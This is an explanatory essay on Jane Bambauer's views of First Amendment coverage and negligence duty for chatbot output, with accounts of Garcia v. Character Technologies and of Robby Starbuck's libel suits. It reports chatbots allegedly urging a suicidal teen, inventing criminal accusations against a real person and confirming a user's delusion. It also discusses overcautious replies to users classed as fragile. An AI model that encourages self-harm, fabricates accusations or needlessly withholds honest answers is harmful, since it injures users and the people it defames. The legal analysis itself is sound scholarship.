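# Jane Bambauer on the First Amendment and the regulation and liability of AI

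## When the First Amendment applies to AI output

Jane Bambauer is an American legal scholar who works on free speech and torts, the civil wrongs for which people can sue for money. She holds posts in law and journalism at the University of Florida, where her courses include torts, the First Amendment, media law and privacy, according to her Levin College of Law faculty profile, *Jane Bambauer*. She has worked out much of her thinking on AI on the podcast Free Speech Unmuted, which she hosts with Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar at the Hoover Institution. She believes that the text a chatbot generates is speech for constitutional purposes, and that some people harmed by that text should be able to win negligence suits over it.

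### Coverage, protection and negligence

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech. Lawyers analyze disputes under it in two steps. The first is coverage, or whether the amendment applies to a rule at all. A ban on dumping solvent in a river raises no speech issue, so courts uphold it on almost any sensible ground. The second is protection, or whether a covered rule survives review, and many do. For example, a law against threatening to kill someone restricts words because of what they mean, but courts uphold it because the Supreme Court has held that true threats, like defamation and incitement, are among the few kinds of speech the government may punish.

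Outside that list, the difficulty of the second step depends on the kind of rule. A content-based rule restricts speech because of what it says. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to such a rule, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and a rule drawn narrowly to serve it. Most content-based rules fail that test. A rule that burdens speech only incidentally, such as a limit on loudspeaker volume, faces an easier test.

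A private lawsuit can raise First Amendment questions even though the amendment restrains only the government. A court is part of the government, and when it orders a company to pay for what the company published, the state is penalising speech. Middle Tennessee State University's guide *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* treats court-imposed liability as a form of regulation for this reason. The Supreme Court reasoned the same way in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), when it threw out an Alabama libel award.

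The most relevant lawsuits allege negligence, which has four elements. The plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable care toward someone), that the defendant breached it, and that the breach caused an injury of a kind the law compensates. None of these elements depends on whether the conduct was speech. Careless words can therefore satisfy them just as careless driving can, which raises the question of whether the First Amendment applies.

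### Two arguments for coverage

In *AI And Free Speech*, an early episode of the podcast, Volokh and Bambauer began with the natural objection that free speech is for speakers, and a computer that generates text more or less on its own is not a speaker. Bambauer gave two replies.

One argument for protecting AI output rests on listener interests, the constitutional interest that readers and users have in receiving information, whoever or whatever produced it. The leading case is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), which concerned a federal statute that told the Post Office to hold back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee asked for it. The Supreme Court struck down the statute because it violated the addressees' First Amendment rights, without deciding whether the foreign senders, some of them governments, had any. Volokh compared this to a law forbidding AI systems to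 output communist propaganda on the theory that software has no rights, which would still interfere with users who want to read it.

Bambauer added the example of commercial speech. When the Supreme Court began to protect advertising in the 1970s, it relied on what consumers gain from hearing about products, and much less on the advertiser's self-expression. Volokh's post on The Volokh Conspiracy, *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, cites *Virginia Pharmacy* (1976) on advertising and *Bellotti* (1978) on corporate speech. He argues that readers can gain at least as much from an AI program as from an advertisement. The comparison could also weaken the case for protecting AI output, since advertising gets less protection than other speech, especially when it misleads. Volokh attributes this weaker protection to other features of advertising,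 such as how easily a seller can check claims about its own product. He cites the legal scholar Jack Balkin as disagreeing on this point. Balkin would treat AI output more like advertising.

Bambauer herself raised a difficulty with the listener argument. Courts may have been generous to listeners because human speakers produce falsehoods at a tolerable rate, and a machine might not. If so, dropping the requirement of a human speaker would strain listener interests in a way the older cases did not. She also doubted that judges would follow the argument to its conclusion. She had written about the right to record video in public for more than a decade and still found that courts protected it unevenly, with some stressing that the footage was political or meant for a broad audience. A court could use that reasoning to treat a private chat with a machine differently.

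Bambauer's preferred argument is that a court should look at what the government is doing and why. If the harm the government wants to reduce can reach people only through communication, because someone reads or hears a message and is distressed by it or does something unwise, then the First Amendment applies and the analysis continues from there. The court doesn't need to decide whether anybody counts as the speaker.

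Bambauer credits this idea to Elena Kagan's work as a law professor, before Kagan joined the Supreme Court. Bambauer did not name a specific work, but the likely source is Kagan's 1996 article *Private Speech, Public Purpose*. The article opens with *United States v. O'Brien*, in which the Supreme Court declared that Congress's purpose is no ground for striking down a law. Kagan argued that free speech doctrine nonetheless works as an indirect search for bad motives. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Nominee Elena Kagan* summarises her view that courts look hardest at the restrictions most likely to come from a wish to suppress some ideas, favour others, or serve the legislators' own interests.

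Bambauer's test is related to this theory but considerably broader. Kagan was explaining why courts review some laws more strictly than others. She called the result "primarily a descriptive theory", as The New York Times has reported, and did not claim that a sensible system of free speech should care only about motive. Bambauer uses the idea to decide whether the First Amendment applies at all, and her test depends on how the harm comes about. A judge who awards damages to a poisoned diner is not trying to suppress an idea, so Kagan's theory gives little reason for concern, but Bambauer's test still brings in the First Amendment if the poisoning resulted from bad advice. The two approaches perhaps overlap most in the line between direct and incidental restrictions on speech. Kagan cited her own article for that distinction in a June 2025 dissent, adding "(sorry)", as noted in The Volokh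 Conspiracy's *See (Sorry)* (2025).

Suppose someone describes a wild mushroom to a chatbot, the chatbot replies that it is edible, and the user eats it and falls ill. (Bambauer mentioned a real incident in which AI-generated content called a harmful mushroom safe.) The injury depends on the user understanding the answer, and would not have happened if the answer had been in a language the user did not know. A user who sues over the injury is therefore asking the state to penalise a message for its effect on the person who understood it, so speech law applies.

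Suppose a driverless car's software misreads its sensors and sends no signal to the brakes, and the car hits a pedestrian. An engineer would call this AI output too, but the pedestrian did not have to understand or believe anything to be hurt, so the lawsuit is an ordinary one about a dangerous machine. Volokh set such cases aside at the start of the episode as matters for other areas of law. The distinction depends on how the harm happens and has little to do with the type of machine. If the same car's voice assistant had told the pedestrian that it was safe to cross, a suit over that sentence would be a speech case.

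The pedestrian could still win. In a later episode, Volokh and Bambauer (2025) discussed how courts have largely shielded publishers and broadcasters from negligence suits, and Bambauer pointed out that plaintiffs do win when one person carelessly tells another that no car is coming. Negligent speech is not an unprotected category, so these verdicts need another explanation, which she thinks courts avoid giving. She wishes they would say openly that the First Amendment applies and that the plaintiff can still win if the state's interest in preventing the harm is well founded and closely fits the facts.

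### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida was the first American court to consider whether the First Amendment covers a chatbot's output, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), a case about a child's death. Character.AI is an app on which users chat with invented characters that run on a large language model (LLM), a system trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it. The facts below come from the court's order and are allegations, which a judge must take as true when a defendant asks for dismissal before any evidence is in.

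Sewell Setzer III downloaded the app in April 2023, when he was 14. He talked mostly with characters modelled on Game of Thrones, especially Daenerys Targaryen, and some of the role play was romantic or sexual. Within a couple of months he could not do without the app. He withdrew from his family, quit the junior varsity basketball team and did worse at school. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media. On February 23, 2024, his parents took his phone away. Five days later he found it and wrote to the Daenerys character that he would come home to her. The character urged him to come as soon as possible, and moments later he took his own life. Bambauer noted on the podcast that the chatbot had earlier told him not to harm himself, and that the filings left it unclear who had first raised the subject.

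His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in October 2024. Her claims included negligence, defective design, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices. The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred all her claims because users have a right to receive the characters' output. Garcia's lawyers answered that expression requires an intention to convey meaning, and that an LLM produces words without that intention.

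On May 20, 2025, Senior Judge Anne Conway accepted half of Character Technologies' argument, ruling that the company could invoke its users' First Amendment rights. Litigants can rarely rely on other people's rights, but Conway compared the company to a beer vendor that the Supreme Court had once allowed to assert the rights of its young male customers. She added in a footnote that the chatbot had no First Amendment rights of its own because it is not a person.

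The other half failed because the users' right to receive speech could be violated only if the app's output was speech, and Conway was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that it was. The defendants had compared the characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court protected in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). Conway replied that they had shown only that chatbots resemble protected media, and that what mattered was how they resemble it. *Brown* protects games because they communicate ideas through devices such as characters, dialogue and plot. A Daenerys chatbot plainly has a character and dialogue, but no person wrote its lines, and this seems to have been the real obstacle.

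Conway looked to *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media platforms could moderate posts. The majority treated a platform's compilation of other people's posts as expressive. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, concurring, wondered how far that went. She wrote that an algorithm that removes posts taking a certain position carries out a choice made by human beings. She was less sure about an algorithm that simply shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like. She also asked whether any human being has made an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to delete "hateful" posts and leave it to an LLM to decide which posts those are. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like these last two cases.

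The passage gives the ruling limited support, because Barrett was asking questions, in a separate opinion, about the rights of platforms as editors. The defendants in *Garcia* were relying on the rights of readers, as Conway had just allowed them to do. If the right belongs to readers, the absence of an editor's choice does little to settle whether the output is protected. Within weeks, *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, criticized the ruling, calling it unfortunate that the answer to the title's question might be no.

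Conway drew a different distinction for the product liability claims. Courts generally refuse to treat ideas and words as products, but they will treat the thing that carries them as a product. She let the claims proceed insofar as they arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". In the app category, she listed the failure to confirm users' ages, the lack of reporting mechanisms, users' inability to block indecent content, and the programming of characters to use human mannerisms. She also found that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care. Only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress failed outright.

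No higher court reviewed the ruling. Character Technologies sought permission to appeal immediately, and the free speech group FIRE filed a brief in support, warning that the ruling might otherwise go unreviewed for years (*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*). A court filing of January 7, 2026 shows that Garcia, the company, its founders and Google agreed to settle, and the defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The filings contained no admission of liability, and the parties did not disclose terms (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). Conway's court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the suit for good cause (JURIST, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked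 to teen suicide*). Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, said that the court had "punted". The case resulted only in one trial judge's refusal to decide the question, early in a suit that ended before the court considered the evidence.

### Bambauer's reply to the ruling

Two weeks before the ruling, Bambauer had called the company's First Amendment argument solid. The day after the ruling, Volokh's blog published her response, *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*. She agreed with Volokh that Florida surely could not forbid ChatGPT to criticise Governor Ron DeSantis, then challenged the passage from *Moody*. She argued that a superhero film is still speech even if Disney approves it purely to give paying audiences what they want and picks the dialogue, backstory and costumes to maximise profit. She thought a chatbot's reply was an even easier case, because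 it consists of words written to address questions the listener chose to ask.

The Disney example refutes the idea that pleasing an audience makes output less expressive. It is a weaker answer to Barrett's other worry. Even if the studio cared only about profit, people wrote the script and knew what was in it, while nobody at Character Technologies knew what Daenerys would write to Sewell Setzer. Bambauer needs one of her two general arguments to address that difference.

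She also pointed out that Conway used the word "expressions" for chatbot output in the product liability section, a fair but minor criticism. But she thought the product ruling itself "seems correct". She wrote that by confining the claims to features such as age checks and content controls, the court had avoided the free speech defences that media companies usually raise against design claims.

Her own test makes this harder to accept than she acknowledges. A missing age check did not injure anyone directly. According to the complaint, it mattered because it let a child into conversations that harmed him, and Conway reasoned the same way when she wrote that the defects had made the harmful interactions possible. A filter for indecent content is closer to speech, because it has to sort messages by their content. Human mannerisms, which Bambauer left out of her summary, are closer still, because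 a character's "uhm" is part of its dialogue. If speech law applies wherever harm must pass through communication, it applies to at least some of the claims on the app side of Conway's line. Those claims would then need First Amendment review, which they might well survive, the age-check claim perhaps most easily.

### Is anyone speaking?

Peter Salib, a law professor, has made the most developed case against First Amendment coverage of AI output. He argues that when a chatbot produces a paragraph, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating (Salib 2024). In his view, the AI has no constitutional rights, and its developers are not conveying the particular sentence on the screen because they built a system that can produce almost any sentence. Nor does a user who asks a question speak the answer. Salib therefore rejects earlier attempts to identify a speaker. Toni Massaro and Helen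 Norton had argued that nothing in existing law rules out rights for a sufficiently complex AI, while Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo had assigned the speech to the programmers.

Salib's concern is also practical. Laws meant to keep AI from causing catastrophes will often limit what the systems may output, and he expects the most effective ones to be hard to defend in court if that output is fully protected speech.

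*Lamont* answers only part of this objection. It shows that Americans can have a right to read material whose sender may have no rights at all, so the objection cannot rest on the chatbot's legal status. But somebody wrote the pamphlets in *Lamont* and meant them, and the same is true of advertisements and corporate statements. Even in Volokh's example of a robot that scans library books and puts *Romeo and Juliet* online with no living author or publisher involved, Shakespeare wrote the play. Salib can accept all of these cases and reply that somebody meant the words in each one. A defender of listeners' rights can say that a clear explanation of a tax form is just as useful no matter who or what wrote it. That seems right, but it extends the precedents to words that nobody meant.

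Bambauer's purpose test is the better answer to Salib because it never requires a court to find a speaker. If a state banned thermometers so that residents would not learn how hot it is, her test would apply the First Amendment because the ban is aimed at what people would learn, even though a thermometer does not mean to say anything. A limit on the mercury in thermometers would not trigger the First Amendment, because it has no such aim. The same reasoning applies to the DeSantis hypothetical, so a court needs no theory of who is speaking when ChatGPT criticises a governor.

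The hypothetical isn't enough to bring *Garcia* under the First Amendment, though. A ban on criticising the governor is suspect because of its motive, and Salib could concede that a censor's motive should count against a law while denying that a wrongful death suit has such a motive. Bambauer therefore has to rely on the broader part of her test, under which the First Amendment applies whenever harm is caused through communication. That would also cover a doctor's bad advice and a swindler's sales pitch, which do their damage by being understood, yet courts seldom treat malpractice or fraud suits as free speech cases.

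Bambauer accepts such a broad test by making First Amendment coverage less of an obstacle to liability. If a court can apply the First Amendment to a careless remark about oncoming traffic and still rule for the person who was hit, it can do the same with a chatbot's output. For someone in Garcia's position, the dispute is then about what she has to prove. On Salib's view, the ordinary elements of negligence would largely decide her case, while on Bambauer's she would also have to persuade the court that the state's reason for awarding damages is sound and fits what happened to her son closely enough to justify a penalty on speech.

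## When AI companies owe a duty of care for harmful advice

The extra showing that Bambauer would require of a plaintiff matters only if the case gets that far. Many negligence suits over words fail sooner because the judge finds that the defendant owed the plaintiff no duty of care. Bambauer examined that obstacle in "Negligent AI Speech: Some Thoughts About Duty", a May 2023 essay in the Journal of Free Speech Law. The essay deals with cases in which a person acts on wrong information from a chatbot and that person or someone else is physically injured.

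### Why she starts with duty

In most negligence suits, nobody disputes that the defendant owed a duty of care. Drivers owe care to everyone on the road, so after a crash the parties argue about whether the driver was careful and what the carelessness caused. In suits over careless speech, the parties dispute whether a duty exists, and a judge often decides that question before hearing any evidence. Bambauer notes in her essay's introduction, which appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Journal of Free Speech Law* announcement, that a claim without a duty fails early even if the plaintiff could have proved everything else.

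She also writes that tort rules have historically absorbed First Amendment principles. That may be why courts say so little about the Constitution in these cases. A judge who fears that liability would deter publishers can rule that the publisher owed no duty, without deciding the constitutional question.

AI makes liability for bad advice matter more because the defendants would often be rich companies. Bad advice has always been plentiful, and the internet made the advice of billions of people visible, but few of those people were worth suing. Bambauer expects much of the misinformation from AI to come from a handful of companies with money, such as OpenAI and Microsoft. Unlike a forager who trusted an anonymous forum post, one who trusted ChatGPT could sue OpenAI.

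In a review of the essay for Jotwell, an online journal in which law professors recommend new work, the legal scholar Margot Kaminski says that Bambauer sorts the likely cases by who gets hurt and how. An AI system may misinform a user who then comes to harm or harms someone else. In a third kind of case, nobody consulted the AI system, though it would have given accurate information that prevented an injury. For each kind of case, Bambauer looks for a familiar analogy, such as a book, a stranger or a doctor, because courts already have duty rules for these.

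### One mushroom, several analogies

The most important precedent is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, a 1991 decision by the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit. Two people picked and cooked mushrooms that *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* described as safe. They became so ill that they needed liver transplants, and they sued the publisher for selling a defective product and, according to MTSU, for negligently failing to verify the book's accuracy. The court rejected both claims, holding that product liability law covers a book's paper and binding but not its ideas, and that a publisher has no duty to investigate whether its books are accurate. The ruling was not quite a constitutional one, but the judges wrote that if they were tempted to create such a duty, the "gentle tug" of the First Amendment would remind them of the social costs.

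If a chatbot made the same error and a court likened its answer to a book, the user would lose at the outset, and Kaminski reports that Bambauer thinks this is the right result under that analogy. The analogy is imperfect because the ruling protected Putnam, which had bought finished copies from a British publisher and had neither written nor edited the text. OpenAI's software composes the sentence that the user reads, which makes the company look more like an author, and *Winter* did not decide what authors owe their readers. When Volokh and Bambauer discussed the case on their podcast, she guessed that courts would hesitate to put so much risk on publishers, and "maybe not even on authors", because the potential liability is so large. But she also said it was time to ask whether the reasoning in *Winter* still makes sense, even if it once did.

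Another passage in the opinion could help plaintiffs. Courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, and the judges in *Winter* likened a chart to a compass and distinguished it from a book about how to use one. They added that software that fails to yield the result it was designed for might also be a product. An app sold to identify mushrooms from photographs seems to fit that description better than a general-purpose chatbot.

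Comparing a chatbot to a stranger has much the same result as comparing it to a book, at least for medical questions. The University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications' *Negligent AI Speech*, a summary of the essay, explains that strangers have little reason to trust each other about personal health, so a court that sees the chatbot as a stranger would probably apply the rules for ordinary speech and mass media. Someone who eats a mushroom because a man at a bus stop called it edible is mostly responsible for the harm himself. But this reasoning depends on how much trust the speaker deserves. The more often a chatbot is right about mushrooms, the more reasonable it is to believe it, and the less the comparison with a stranger protects the company.

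Doctors, by contrast, have a special relationship with their patients and must give advice that meets the standards of their profession. The summary suggests that courts could come to see a specialised medical or financial system as a virtual physician or adviser and impose the same duties on it. A service that offered itself as a doctor would then owe a duty to a user who sent it a photograph of the mushroom, and the case would be about whether the service met the professional standard. A general chatbot is harder to classify because people ask it medical questions whether or not its maker invites them to. On the Hoover Institution (2025) podcast episode about *Garcia*, Bambauer said that the chatbot in that case did not have a special relationship with its user. She also said she was glad that courts had not accepted theories that would make technology companies fiduciaries of their users,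 with a duty of loyalty like a lawyer's.

Her most unusual comparison is to "wandering precocious children", which she calls "useful, if strained". Parents are not automatically liable for what a child does, but a court can hold them liable for negligent supervision if they should have anticipated the danger. An AI company's liability would similarly depend on what it had done to find and correct recurring errors. If OpenAI had received a series of reports that ChatGPT was calling death caps edible and had done nothing, the next victim would have a good claim. An isolated error about an obscure species would be much harder to blame on poor supervision. This is probably the best of the analogies, because it matches the control that developers have. Employees do not approve each answer, but they can test the system, read complaints and retrain it.

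### People who never saw the answer

If the user serves the mushrooms to dinner guests, the argument that people should be wary of strangers' advice doesn't apply to the guests, because they never read the chatbot's answer. A court following *Winter* could still dismiss their suit, since a publisher that owes no duty to its own readers is unlikely to owe one to those readers' guests. The guests would have a better chance under the professional analogy, because professionals sometimes owe duties to people who aren't their clients.

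The best-known example is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which a patient told a university therapist that he intended to kill a young woman and later did so. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist in that position must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The therapist's duty arose from what the patient said, whereas in the mushroom case the danger comes from what the chatbot tells the user. An AI company could face both kinds of claim. According to Lawfare, it is largely unresolved what should happen when a chatbot, rather than a clinician, has foreknowledge of harm.

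The remaining group of cases concerns harm caused by failing to use AI. For example, a restaurant serves foraged mushrooms without checking them, although a widely available AI system would have identified the poisonous one. If such systems become reliable enough, a court might say that a careful cook would have used one. Kaminski compares this part of the essay to earlier work by Michael Froomkin and Ian Kerr on how machine learning could change doctors' liability. This reasoning is hard to reconcile with the stranger analogy, because a court that blames the restaurant for not consulting the AI can't easily say that a poisoned user was foolish to rely on it.

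### A presumption against duty

Bambauer concludes that existing duty rules could fail to produce "optimal deterrence" if courts do not adapt them. Liability deters optimally when it leads people to take the precautions that are worth their cost and no others. She thinks the rules could be too broad, too narrow, or both, depending on the analogies courts choose.

In the mushroom case, if the book analogy shields OpenAI completely, the company has no legal reason to add even a simple warning against relying on a chatbot to decide whether a wild mushroom is safe to eat. If OpenAI owes a doctor's duty of care for every answer about health, it may stop answering, and people who would have received good advice will get none. Courts could make both mistakes at once by treating a specialised medical chatbot as a professional and a general one as a book. The makers of the specialised chatbot would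 then face malpractice suits even if they had built it with great care, while a general chatbot could give worse answers to the same questions without any risk of liability for its maker.

Even so, Bambauer writes that courts are "probably best served by starting with the presumption" that AI output creates the same tort duties as Google search results or mass media. In most cases that would mean no duty, though the presumption could be rebutted. Kaminski reports Bambauer's view that constitutional protection for AI output falls well short of "absolute immunity", especially in negligence claims over physical harm.

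*Winter* and similar cases support the mass media half of the presumption, but the search engine half has less support. Courts have rarely decided what a search engine owes its users, because Section 230, the 1996 statute that shields online services from liability for other people's content, usually ends such suits first. The University of Florida summary cites a Supreme Court decision that found Twitter and Google had no duty when people used their platforms as intended. That appears to be *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), which concerned whether the companies had aided terrorism under a federal statute. The decision shows that the justices were reluctant to blame a general service for what its worst users did, but it did not involve false advice written by a company's own software.

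### When careless words do create liability

People can be liable in negligence for what they say, as when someone wrongly tells a pedestrian that no car is coming. Section 311 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, states the general rule. Someone who negligently gives false information is liable for physical harm to a person who acts in reasonable reliance on it, and to others whom the speaker should have expected to be put in danger. The rule does not require a special relationship. The pedestrian relies on a stranger, but one who can see the road and knows that the pedestrian is about to cross.

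Bambauer described a similar possible rule for AI companies, under which a court would ask whether the speaker could have known that a listener was likely to act on the information and get hurt. She could imagine such a rule developing over time, even though courts have refused to apply one to publishers or to music producers whose songs may inspire crimes. She could also imagine courts finding that no compromise works for companies that produce so much information, and settling on something close to immunity.

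Under such a rule, much would depend on the conversation. A user who asks which mushrooms grow in Florida gets something like an encyclopedia page, but one who uploads a photograph of a mushroom and says they are about to cook it is in a position much closer to the pedestrian's.

Volokh also distinguishes false statements of fact from encouragement. He thinks the law could restrict a chatbot's claim that a poisonous mushroom is safe, because factual falsehoods generally have no constitutional value of their own. He thinks the First Amendment argument is much stronger if a chatbot tells a user that cocaine is dangerous but fun, since the government can punish people for advocating illegal conduct only if they intend to bring it about imminently and are likely to succeed. The mushroom case is therefore one of the easier ones for a plaintiff, while claims that a chatbot encouraged despair or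 an obsession are harder because they may not involve any false statement.

### What a chatbot can infer about its user

Volokh and Bambauer spent much of the Hoover Institution episode, recorded in May 2025, on those harder claims. Volokh began with older cases in which plaintiffs had sued over Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution", a television stunt that children copied, and a description of a dangerous sexual practice in Hustler magazine. They lost because courts would not restrict what everyone else could hear or read because of a few tragedies. He conceded that a private conversation might be different, since a speaker who ignores warning signs in one listener could be held liable without any threat to books or songs.

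Bambauer had raised the same possibility. She thought she might breach a duty of ordinary care if she brought up suicide with a teenager who was plainly obsessed with their conversations and whose mental health she could see getting worse. This matters to her position because a duty of ordinary care could apply even if she were not the teenager's doctor.

Volokh did not think the idea applied to AI. He saw chatbots as algorithms designed to speak to a large number of people, even though they customise their replies, and he doubted that companies could tell a suicidal user from one who was playing along. He would therefore keep the usual rule against negligence liability.

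Bambauer was less sure. She noted that a company could call a suicide unforeseeable if its safeguards meant the chatbot did more good than harm overall. In her view, the plaintiff would have to show that the company should have foreseen that this user, and others like him, would probably kill themselves because of the chatbot when they otherwise would not have. That is a demanding standard. A medicine can help most patients and still pose an obvious danger to one whose chart lists an allergy, and a long chat history can similarly show that a particular user is at risk.

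She then made much the same point. A record company knows nothing about the people who hear a song on the radio, but an online service makes its users log in and keeps a record of what they write. Tort scholars often want to put liability on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply, which might be a company with that much information. She did not like where this could lead, and joked about a library robot that tells a young Eugene Volokh he is in no state to read *Romeo and Juliet*. But she wanted to "reserve the possibility" that the policy behind the current rules might look less sound if a system could read facial expressions and infer vulnerabilities. One of her papers in progress is called "Reconsidering Tort Duty When AI Makes Everything Foreseeable".

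Volokh replied that foreseeability is necessary for negligence but not sufficient. A reporter who writes about a man accused of abusing children can foresee that some reader may attack the man, but the newspaper is still not liable. A court must also find the conduct unreasonable, and in a speech case it must consider the valuable speech that liability would deter. He then described a user whom the software has classified as fragile. Search engines withhold upsetting news from this user, and the chatbot becomes cautious and false just when the user begs it to talk like a normal person. He was more open to special rules for children, whose age a service can often establish with some confidence.

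His worry about fragile adults is a good reason for courts not to require companies to screen everyone. It is a weaker reason when a user has said outright that he plans to kill himself, because the company can see the danger without a psychological profile. A duty limited to such explicit warnings would not affect most adults' conversations, but it also would not cover many of the people Bambauer had in mind.

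### Proposals for a wider duty

Ketan Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, starts from the opposite presumption in the 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. Ramakrishnan regards ordinary negligence as the one kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers already, because it governs every activity that poses a foreseeable risk of injury. On that view, OpenAI owes the mushroom eater a duty from the start, and the parties should argue about whether the company took reasonable care. Bambauer would start with the protection that publishers have and look for a reason to remove it.

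Ramakrishnan also wants to extend the duty to injuries that negligence law mostly doesn't cover. Suppose a company carelessly releases an AI sales agent that cheats a customer, or a chatbot that draws a child into sexual conversations and leaves the child severely distressed. Neither victim is physically injured, so the developer generally owes no duty under existing doctrine. Ramakrishnan wants courts to require developers to take care not to release systems whose behaviour would be an intentional tort or a crime if a person did it. He thinks a general duty not to upset users would go too far, because it could make a company liable for retiring a chatbot that people had grown attached to.

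One of his reasons conflicts directly with Bambauer's views. He argues that courts have been readier to protect people from financial loss when those people depend heavily on the other party, and that someone who reasonably believes what a fraudulent chatbot says depends on its developer's care. Bambauer welcomed courts' refusal to base special duties on that kind of dependence. But the law already punishes fraudulent speech, so the First Amendment is a weaker objection to his sales agent example than to a suit over honest bad advice.

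His other main proposal is to let a jury infer from a model's clear malfunction that the developer was careless, without further evidence of what it did wrong. His examples include a chatbot that encourages a minor's suicide and one that confirms a psychotic man's belief that his mother is plotting to kill him. A wrong answer about a blurry photograph of a mushroom may not count, since experts make that mistake too. Bambauer wants any penalty on speech to fit the facts closely, so she would find it difficult to accept a verdict based on the conversation alone. Ramakrishnan himself acknowledges that liability can discourage companies from investigating the dangers of their own systems. A duty based on what a company has inferred about its users could have the same effect.

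Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, worries that AI companies will escape liability because their systems are so unpredictable. In states where duty depends heavily on foreseeability, a developer might defeat a claim by saying that it could not have foreseen the strange sequence of events that led to an injury. Abungu would have courts ask more broadly whether it is foreseeable that autonomous agents will injure people through malfunction, misalignment (pursuing goals their makers did not intend) or misuse. If so, the developer owes a duty, and the details of the accident matter only for breach and causation. Abungu argues that developers chose performance over systems they could understand and predict, and should not benefit from the resulting unpredictability.

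Much of this is compatible with Bambauer's position. Abungu's opening examples are a hospital scheduling agent that wrongly delays a heart patient's surgery and a home system that turns on a stove while the resident sleeps. Neither injury depends on the victim reading or believing anything, so Bambauer's test would treat both as ordinary accidents. The two positions conflict when an agent injures someone by giving advice. Anyone can foresee that a chatbot will sometimes be wrong about mushrooms and that somebody will get sick, so a duty based on that category of harm would exist in every such case. But Putnam could have foreseen the same thing about its encyclopedia and paid an expert to check the book before selling it, and the court still found no duty. An AI developer can't check every answer in advance, but Abungu would respond that the developer chose to build such a system.

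## Defamation and design-defect claims against AI companies

A user who falls ill from a mushroom that a chatbot wrongly called safe may lose in court because the company owed no duty of care. Someone whom a chatbot wrongly calls a convicted fraudster has a better chance, because defamation law compensates people for false statements that damage their reputations and has never exempted publishers. Proving what the company knew is usually the hardest part, since no employee wrote the statement or read it before it appeared.

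### What the plaintiff has to prove

Volokh and Bambauer explain in *When Words Become Legal Weapons* (2026) that a defamation claim requires a false statement of fact about an identifiable plaintiff that reaches at least one other person and tends to injure the plaintiff's reputation. Private figures must generally also show that the speaker was negligent about the facts. Public officials and public figures must prove actual malice, which means that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, regardless of any spite. A reporter who sincerely trusts an unreliable source is careless but does not act with actual malice.

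Volokh applies the actual malice and negligence standards to the people who run the software, because software itself doesn't know things or take care. In an early episode of his podcast with Bambauer, he said that a company acts with actual malice if its employees learn that the program is making a particular false statement about someone and do nothing to block it. A company would be negligent if it designed the program carelessly, such as by making a choice that foreseeably produces a lot of libel and that it could easily have avoided. A private figure might win by showing that a chatbot invented a newspaper quotation and that the company had not built in a simple check for whether the article existed.

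That standard could also affect what chatbots write about public figures. Volokh points out in *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability* (The Volokh Conspiracy) that a reporter usually knows whether a story is about a senator or a private citizen, while an AI program probably can't reliably distinguish the two. A company worried about negligence suits from private citizens might therefore make its program's answers about senators more cautious too.

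Section 230 protects social media companies from most such suits. If a Facebook user posts a libel, the victim can sue the user but not Meta. But the statute covers only information that someone else provided, so Volokh thinks it doesn't extend to text that an AI company's own program generates. He considers the argument especially strong when the program makes up an accusation.

Some newer suits are less clear-cut. In June 2026, Volokh counted the eighth and ninth AI libel suits in US courts, both alleging that AI summaries overstated accusations in published documents (The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026)). A company that repeated such an accusation word for word would have a better claim to immunity. But if a summary changes "regulators charged him with fraud" to "he committed fraud," the program has added the damaging part.

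### Starbuck's suits against Meta and Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, sued Meta in a Delaware state court in April 2025. According to Volokh and Bambauer's account of the complaint, Starbuck had seen a post quoting output from Meta's chatbot that linked him to the January 6 riot at the US Capitol and the QAnon conspiracy theory. He replied that the claims were false, and his lawyers told Meta to stop them. Meta apparently took some steps, but months later its new voice feature allegedly generated claims that he had pleaded guilty to disorderly conduct over the riot and had promoted Holocaust denial. The parties settled in August 2025, before any court ruled on his theory, and Starbuck went on to advise Meta on AI bias.

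On October 22, 2025, Starbuck sued Google for $15 million. According to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*, a Google spokesman responded that the claims mostly concerned errors by the earlier chatbot Bard that the company had dealt with in 2023. That doesn't fit the suit, which is based on 22 statements that Starbuck dates to between August 14 and October 17, 2025. They include invented accusations of sexual assault, an invented criminal record and an invented role in the January 6 riot. Judge Adams notes in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) that Google does not contend that any of the statements are true.

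Starbuck says he had warned Google repeatedly. He complained publicly about Bard in December 2023, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. Two months later she wrote that she had tried and failed to help and had resigned. He sent letters that reached Google's legal department on July 31 and August 12, 2025, shortly before the first of the 22 statements.

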